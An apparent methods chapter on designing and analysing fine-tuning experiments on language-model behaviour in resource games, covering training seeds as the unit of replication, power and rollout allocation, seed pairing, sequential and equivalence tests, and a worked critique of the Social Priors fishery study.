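
The counts are correct, but the paragraph omits the fact that each condition had only one training run. Its interval treats 1,000 related choices as independent and leaves out variation between training seeds. The paragraph also presents the difference between two checkpoints as the effect of a method, and the word "cooperative" covers far more behaviour than one move in one game.

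A better version is longer, mostly because it describes what the team did:

> We fine-tuned one model on examples of restoring and one control model on matched data without them. We trained no other models. These two models and the untouched base model then each played 50 fresh rollouts of 20 rounds from the same new starting positions, with the same software and temperature. The model trained on restoring restored in 620 of 1,000 rounds (62%, 95% interval 53% to 71%), the control model in 210 (21%, 14% to 28%) and the base model in 80 (8%, 3% to 13%). The intervals allow for correlation within rollouts and describe only these three checkpoints. Because we used one training seed per condition, we do not estimate the average effect of the restoring examples or how often this recipe would produce a model that restores.

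## Designing a study that can establish an effect

The ten invented training runs gave an estimated effect of 22.8 points, with an interval from −5 to 50. That interval is too wide to act on, but the team can use the runs as a pilot to estimate roughly how much the results vary and plan a larger study. They should write down the whole design before training another model.

### Claim, score and controls

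A claim should say what the study holds fixed and what it averages over. For take or restore, it might read:

> Fine-tuning this base model with this recipe on examples of restoring makes it restore in a larger share of its choices than fine-tuning it on matched examples without restoring. This holds on average over training seeds, in the 20-round game at temperature 1.

This claim applies only to the one dataset used in each condition. A claim about examples of restoring in general would require a newly generated dataset for each training run. The analysis would stay the same because each run would still produce one number.

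The score is the share of restoring choices, with unreadable choices kept in the denominator. The game should leave the score room to rise or fall. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied how edits to an agent's record of its past actions affect its later work. They aimed for tasks that each model solved 25% to 75% of the time, because an effect of a few points can't show up in a model that nearly always fails or succeeds. They checked the solve rates on separate tasks.

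The next step is to set Δ, the smallest difference that matters, which should depend on the decision the study will inform. In the 20-round game, a rise of 20 points in the restore share leaves 40 more units in the stock per rollout. Suppose the team decides that a smaller rise wouldn't justify collecting the examples, so Δ = 20 points.

The main comparison is between models trained on restoring and control-trained models. Two other models play from the same starting positions as reference points: the untouched base model and the base model with an instruction to restore. The team names the main comparison in advance so that it can't later choose whichever of the three comparisons with the restoring-trained models shows the best-looking gap.

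### How many training runs

If both conditions have a standard deviation of σ between training runs, and each has *n* runs, the difference between their averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To be significant, the measured difference must exceed z_{α/2} standard errors. For it to do so in most studies, the true difference has to be larger still, by another z_β standard errors. Setting Δ equal to that total and solving for *n* gives

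n ≥ 2((z_{α/2} + z_β)σ/Δ)²

Here α is the accepted rate of false alarms when there is no effect, and β is the accepted chance of missing a true effect of size Δ. The power is 1 − β. For the usual α of 5%, z_{α/2} is 1.96, and for 90% power, z_β is 1.28.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos used this formula after finding that their Greek-reasoning scores had a standard deviation of 4.4 points between seeds. Because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed, the formula gave about 11 runs per condition for a difference of 6.3 points and about 40 for a difference of 3.2 points.

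The invented conditions have very different spreads, so the sum of their variances, 503.2 + 57.5 = 560.7, replaces 2σ²:

n ≥ (1.96 + 1.28)² × 560.7/20² = 14.7

The formula therefore gives 15 runs per condition, but this is too few because it treats the spread as known. With 15 runs the power is about 87%, and reaching 90% takes 17.

The formula's error is much larger in small studies. If the team had taken Δ from the 41-point gap between its original two models, the formula would have given four runs per condition, and the real power to detect a gap that large would have been roughly 70% instead of 90%. If the true effect were 22.8 points, a study of that size would detect it only about 30% of the time. This is a good reason not to use a pilot's effect as Δ.

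The pilot's estimate of the spread between runs is uncertain too. Knopov and Shvai, who recommend a pilot of four to six runs per method, tested how well such pilots work for planning by simulating studies with 1,000 small image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. For each study, they drew a pilot of five runs per arm, calculated how many runs would give 80% power, and drew that many new ones. The aim was to show that two identical methods perform alike, but planning a study to detect a difference poses the same problem. The studies succeeded only 66% of the time with one tolerance for differences and 60% with a stricter one.

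A variance estimated from a few runs is too low more often than too high. Small pilots also tend to miss rare failures. With ten pilot runs, there is a 60% chance that none uses a seed from the worst 5%.

To fix this, they recommend planning with the upper 80% confidence bound on the pilot's variance instead of the estimate. This raised the success rates to 80% and 78%, but the average total number of runs rose from 34 to 50 and from 77 to 121. They also advise leaving pilot runs out of the final test, because the pilot results determined the number of runs.

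For the invented pilot, which has 4.9 degrees of freedom, the bound on the summed variance is about 1,210, more than twice the estimate. Using the bound instead of the estimate raises the planned number of runs per condition from 15 to 32.

The team can reduce the total number of runs by training fewer controls. For a fixed total, the standard error is smallest when each condition's share of the runs is proportional to its standard deviation. The restoring runs have about three times the standard deviation of the controls, so 39 restoring runs and 13 controls give the same precision as 32 of each, with 12 fewer runs. But this ratio also comes from the pilot, and if the controls turn out to vary as much as the restoring runs, the uneven split will be clearly less precise than an even one.

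### How many rollouts per run

Every hour spent on rollouts is an hour not spent on training another model. Let a training run cost C_t and a rollout C_r. Let σ_s be the standard deviation between training runs and σ_r the standard deviation between rollouts from one checkpoint. If *n* runs in a condition each play *m* rollouts, the variance of the condition's average is

(σ_s² + σ_r²/m)/n

and the cost is n(C_t + mC_r). With a budget B, the team can afford n = B/(C_t + mC_r) runs, so the variance becomes

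(σ_s² + σ_r²/m)(C_t + mC_r)/B

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on *m*. One is mσ_s²C_r, which grows with more rollouts, and the other is σ_r²C_t/m, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

m = (σ_r/σ_s)√(C_t/C_r)

The budget has dropped out. A richer team should train more models, not play more rollouts with each.

Suppose a training run takes four hours on one processor and a rollout takes one minute, so C_t/C_r = 240. In the invented restoring condition, σ_r is about 30 points and σ_s is about 22 once rollout noise is removed. The best number of rollouts per run is then (30/22) × √240, or about 21. The table shows what 80 hours would allow for this condition.

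| Rollouts per run | Training runs | Standard error of the condition's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 8.5 points |
| 5 | 19 | 5.9 points |
| 21 | 18 | 5.4 points |
| 50 | 16 | 5.6 points |
| 500 | 6 | 9.0 points |

About 10 to 50 rollouts per run work nearly as well as 21, so rough estimates of the costs and spreads are good enough. Collecting 500 rollouts per run is a serious mistake, because it would measure six checkpoints very precisely but leave the recipe's average less certain than five rollouts from each of 19 checkpoints would.

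Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, analyse the same trade-off for sampling answers from a language model, with prompts in place of training runs. When a new prompt takes no work or compute beyond its rollouts, the best design is one rollout per prompt. Repeating a prompt is worthwhile only if adding a new one takes extra work or compute. Adding a training run always does, so a study of fine-tuning should sample more than one rollout from each trained model.

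### Using the same seeds in both conditions

The team could train one restoring model and one control model with seed 1, another pair with seed 2, and so on, then analyse the differences within pairs. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends this as a way to detect smaller differences without more runs. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the formula:

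variance with pairing = variance without pairing − (2/n) × covariance

The covariance is positive if a seed that gives a high score in one condition also tends to give a high score in the other. Subtracting one score from the other then partly cancels the variation due to the seed. If the covariance is negative, pairing makes the estimate less precise.

In Sharma's own case, pairing runs by seed greatly improved precision. A simulated government learned to set taxes with and without a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds in both conditions. Results with and without the basic income had correlations between 0.68 and 0.99. In one version, the basic income lowered wealth inequality by 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paired 95% interval for this change was −0.052 to −0.027, while the unpaired one was −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Sharma suggests this is because the seed determines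 which of a few tax regimes the government settles into, and adding the basic income only adjusts the details.

Sharing a seed doesn't always make results more similar. Knopov and Shvai examined two methods of training an image model, each run with the same two seeds. The two methods' scores for individual images had a correlation of 0.878 when the seeds matched and 0.876 when they didn't.

There is little reason to expect pairing runs by seed to help much with take or restore. The restoring runs seem either to learn the behaviour or not, and the control data contains no restoring to learn, so a seed that works well in one condition needn't work well in the other. Pairing is more promising for comparing two versions of the restoring recipe, but using the same seed number isn't enough. The team has to match what the seed controls, by giving both adapters the same starting values and presenting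 corresponding examples in the same order.

Pairing also makes the estimate of the spread less certain, because five pairs give only five differences. If the ten invented runs had been five pairs with a correlation of 0.5, the interval would have narrowed from between −5 and 50 to between −2 and 47. With no correlation, it would have widened to between −7 and 52.

Matching the rollouts is safer. All the checkpoints can play from the same starting positions, so an easy or hard start doesn't skew the comparison. A table in *OSCC* (2026), a study of learning in games with hidden information, shows how much pairing can reduce this kind of noise. In each of five training seeds, the paired variance was about 44% of the independent variance, based on 5,120 groups of samples per seed. *OSCC* reports the groups by seed and doesn't count them as 25,600 training runs.

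### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is to train the planned number of models and analyse the results once. Testing after every few runs and stopping at the first significant result can save hours of training, but each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. With five equally spaced tests, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% becomes a real rate of about 14%.

Some tests stay valid however often the team checks the results. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe describe one that works like a series of bets. The team starts with a stake of 1. After each new pair of runs, it multiplies the stake by 1 + λY, where Y is the restoring run's restore share minus the control run's, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 fixed in advance. If training on restoring doesn't raise the average restore share, the stake isn't expected to grow, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of its ever reaching 20 to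 1 in 20. The team can therefore stop and declare an effect as soon as the stake reaches 20.

Pairing the invented runs in the order in which the earlier table listed them gives differences of 0.41, 0.04, 0.24, 0.06 and 0.39. With λ = 1, the stake after five pairs is

1.41 × 1.04 × 1.24 × 1.06 × 1.39 = 2.7

This is well short of 20. If later pairs repeated the same pattern, the stake would pass 20 at the 16th pair. Sixteen pairs is about the size of the fixed study planned from the pilot's spread, but here the team could stop earlier if the results were better and continue if they were worse.

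The team must update the stake after each pair of training runs, not after each rollout. Updating after every rollout would produce conclusive evidence about one checkpoint without testing the recipe. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe show a similar problem. They sampled answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 to competition maths problems and tested whether the model gave its most common answer more than half the time. Averaged over the problems, it didn't, but a test that accumulated evidence within single problems gave a positive result on 24% of them. Those results could be correct for the individual problems without being evidence about the average.

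### Showing that behaviour did not change

Sometimes the team hopes to find no difference, for instance when testing whether a cheaper recipe restores the model's behaviour just as well. A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that there is no difference, because a small study will usually give a p-value that high even when a difference exists.

Knopov and Shvai recommend two one-sided tests. The team first fixes a margin, the largest difference it is willing to ignore, such as 10 points. One test asks whether the data rule out the cheaper recipe being worse by 10 points or more, and the other whether they rule out its being better by 10 points or more. If both succeed at the 5% level, the recipes are equivalent within the margin. An equivalent procedure is to calculate a 90% interval for the difference and check that all of it lies between −10 and 10. (The interval is 90% and not 95% because each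 test leaves 5% on one side.)

Suppose the team wants to test whether control training leaves restoring unchanged, using an equivalence margin of 10 points. The five invented control runs average 23%, 15 points above the base model, and the 90% interval for the rise is 8 to 22 points. The team can't declare equivalence because the interval extends beyond the margin. The interval also excludes zero, so the control training probably did raise restoring.

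The number of runs for an equivalence test, assuming that the true difference is exactly zero, is approximately

n ≥ 2((z_{1−α} + z_{(1+π)/2})σ/margin)²

where π is the power. For a 5% level and 80% power, the two *z* values are 1.645 and 1.28. Showing that two restoring recipes with a standard deviation of 22.4 points are equivalent to within 10 points would take about 86 runs of each. With a margin of 20 points, it would take 22.

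Knopov had run into this problem in an earlier study. It compared two ways of training an image model, with two runs each, on how well the model told familiar kinds of image from unfamiliar ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the averages were 0.702 and 0.708, a difference smaller than the equivalence margin of 0.01. But the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043, past the margin in both directions, so the test did not establish equivalence.

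Knopov and Shvai calculate that with two runs per method, the study had about a 3% chance of certifying equivalence, even if the methods were identical. It would have needed 12 runs per method for an 80% chance, or about 42 if the true difference was the observed 0.006. These numbers are rough, because a spread estimated from four runs could be far too high or too low. When their formula gives fewer than five runs, Knopov and Shvai advise using five, because the formula is unreliable for such small numbers.

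### Writing the verdicts before the results

The team reduces each training run to one number, the share of restoring choices across all its rollouts. It then calculates a Welch interval from those numbers and compares the interval with a list of verdicts written in advance.

Pakhomov and colleagues defined three possible verdicts in advance. An effect is resolved if its interval excludes zero in a stated direction. It is ruled out if the interval excludes the size of effect that an explanation needs. Otherwise it is unresolved, which they never treat as weak support or as evidence of no effect. In one experiment, the effect had to exceed 3 percentage points, and they called it unresolved even though its interval began at 2.989.

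With Δ = 20, the team's list could look like this.

| Example interval for the effect | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 24 to 46 | Training on restoring raises restoring by enough to matter |
| 6 to 38 | It raises restoring, but perhaps not by enough to matter |
| 3 to 15 | It raises restoring, but by too little to matter |
| −8 to 12 | An effect large enough to matter is ruled out |
| −5 to 50 | Unresolved |

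The interval from the ten pilot runs leaves the question unresolved. An unresolved result is still worth publishing, with every run's score, because another team can combine those scores with its own or use them to plan a study. The report should also state how many runs would probably settle the question. Before the study starts, a team that wants to be able to add runs after an unclear result has to choose a test that allows this.

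The written plan should also specify how to handle failures. Pakhomov and colleagues counted an agent's ordinary failures, including running out of steps, as results, but treated model errors, failed restorations and runs that hit a spending limit as missing data. They could repeat an incomplete set of trials only as a whole, and they counted only the first complete attempt. In a fine-tuning study, a machine crash halfway through training justifies rerunning the same seed, but a completed run counts as a result even if the model it produces writes gibberish. Dropping that run would make the recipe look more reliable than it is.

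Plans can also fail for practical reasons. The analysis script that Pakhomov and colleagues had registered for one experiment would not run because it needed a file that their data-collection software couldn't write. They rewrote the analysis from the registered plan, had a second version written without reference to the first, confirmed that both gave the same results for all 16 comparisons and 12 averages, and reported the change. A team can avoid most problems of this kind by running its analysis script on the pilot data first.

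### A worked case: *Social Priors*

*Social Priors* comes closer to this design than most fine-tuning studies, and it shows how much a study's conclusions depend on its unit of replication and reference group. The researchers tested whether reading about people's motives changes how a model treats others. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on about 12,000 invented news articles, reports and forum threads describing why people use AI chatbots. These users mostly want to help others in the prosocial documents and to exploit others in the antisocial ones. Both sets cover the same tasks and settings.

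The researchers trained three models on each set, with different training seeds, and had each one play five simulations of the GovSim fishery. The reference, a single checkpoint of Qwen3-32B without the documents, also played five. Some groups had five copies of one model, and others had four reference agents and one trained agent.

| Group of five agents | Trained models | Simulations | Reached month 12 | Average months |
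|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reference | – | 5 | 5 | 12.0 |
| All prosocial | 3 | 15 | 6 | 9.3 |
| All antisocial | 3 | 15 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Four reference, one prosocial | 3 | 15 | 14 | 11.7 |
| Four reference, one antisocial | 3 | 15 | 0 | 3.7 |

In the groups made up entirely of prosocial or antisocial agents, the difference between 6 of 15 and 0 of 15 simulations is significant if we treat the simulations as independent (p = 0.017, Fisher's exact test). But each condition has only three training runs, and a permutation test on so few runs can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.10.

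The interpretation of the six successes also depends on how they were distributed across the three prosocial models. If each model succeeded in two of its five simulations, all three training runs produced the same success rate. If one succeeded in all five, another in one and the third in none, no model succeeded at the average rate of 40%, and an interval based on the three models would include every possible rate. *Social Priors* gives only the total in its results table. Depending on how strongly results from the same model are correlated, the 15 simulations could be equivalent to anywhere from 3 to 15 independent ones. The number may well be nearer 3, because all the agents ran at temperature 0.

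The totals show that every prosocial model's groups lasted longer on average than any antisocial model's. The 15 prosocial groups lasted 139 months altogether. The third model's average would be lowest if the other two had all six surviving groups and their other four groups collapsed as late as possible, after 11 months. Those ten groups would account for 116 months, leaving 23 for the third model, or 4.6 months per group. The antisocial groups lasted 17 months altogether and at least one month each, so no antisocial model can have averaged more than 1.4 months. This complete separation is the strongest result that three runs per condition can give, and the size of the difference makes it more convincing than p = 0.10 suggests.

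The effect is clearer in the groups with one replaced agent. Since 14 of the 15 prosocial groups survived, the three prosocial models' survival rates must have been 100%, 100% and 80%, while the antisocial models' rates were all 0%. If each training run counts as one observation, the average difference is 93 percentage points, with a 95% interval that starts at 65. That interval assumes a bell curve, which is doubtful for rates this close to 0% and 100%, but the agents' catches also support an effect. In the first month, the antisocial agent took 23.3 tons on average and the prosocial one took 10, the sustainable share. Three training runs are enough when the effect is this large compared with the spread.

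The researchers handled the nesting carefully. They calculated the error bands on their fishery graphs from the three training-seed averages and presented the pooled figures only as descriptive. A reader who sees "15 runs" in the table could easily miss this.

Reference groups survived in all five simulations, while prosocial groups survived in 40%. On these figures, prosocial training made groups worse at sustaining the lake, and antisocial training made them much worse still. Someone who saw only the prosocial and antisocial results might instead conclude that prosocial training teaches models to look after a shared resource. The 40% slightly overstates survival, because one of the six surviving groups emptied the lake in month 12, which the scoring rule counts as reaching the end.

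Fine-tuning on documents may have lowered survival by damaging the models' ability to play. Some models still answered with article-like text or in the wrong format, even after extra training on tool calls. Negotiation made up 79% of the discussion in reference groups but only 36% in prosocial groups. The drop in survival from the reference may therefore have little to do with prosocial content. The drop is also uncertain because the reference is a single checkpoint, and five successes out of five are consistent with a true survival rate as low as 48%.

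The results differed with a second base model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. The reference groups survived in three of five simulations, and all 15 prosocial groups collapsed. The contrast between single replaced agents was more consistent across the two base models. With OLMo, 7 of 15 groups survived with a prosocial agent and none survived with an antisocial one. The OLMo models didn't get the extra tool-call training, so the two experiments aren't identical. More training seeds on Qwen would not have revealed this difference between base models.

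Two additions would make the fishery experiment much more informative. One is a fourth training run per condition, which would lower the smallest possible p-value to 0.03. Each new model would take 22 to 30 hours on one processor. The other is a control for the effect of training on documents at all. The researchers had already trained three models on a matched set of documents in which users just want to get a task done, but the fishery comparisons don't include them. Testing those models would require only the short tool-call training and 15 more simulations. If the fishery also survived in about 40% of those simulations, the damage would probably come from the document training itself and not from the documents' descriptions of people.
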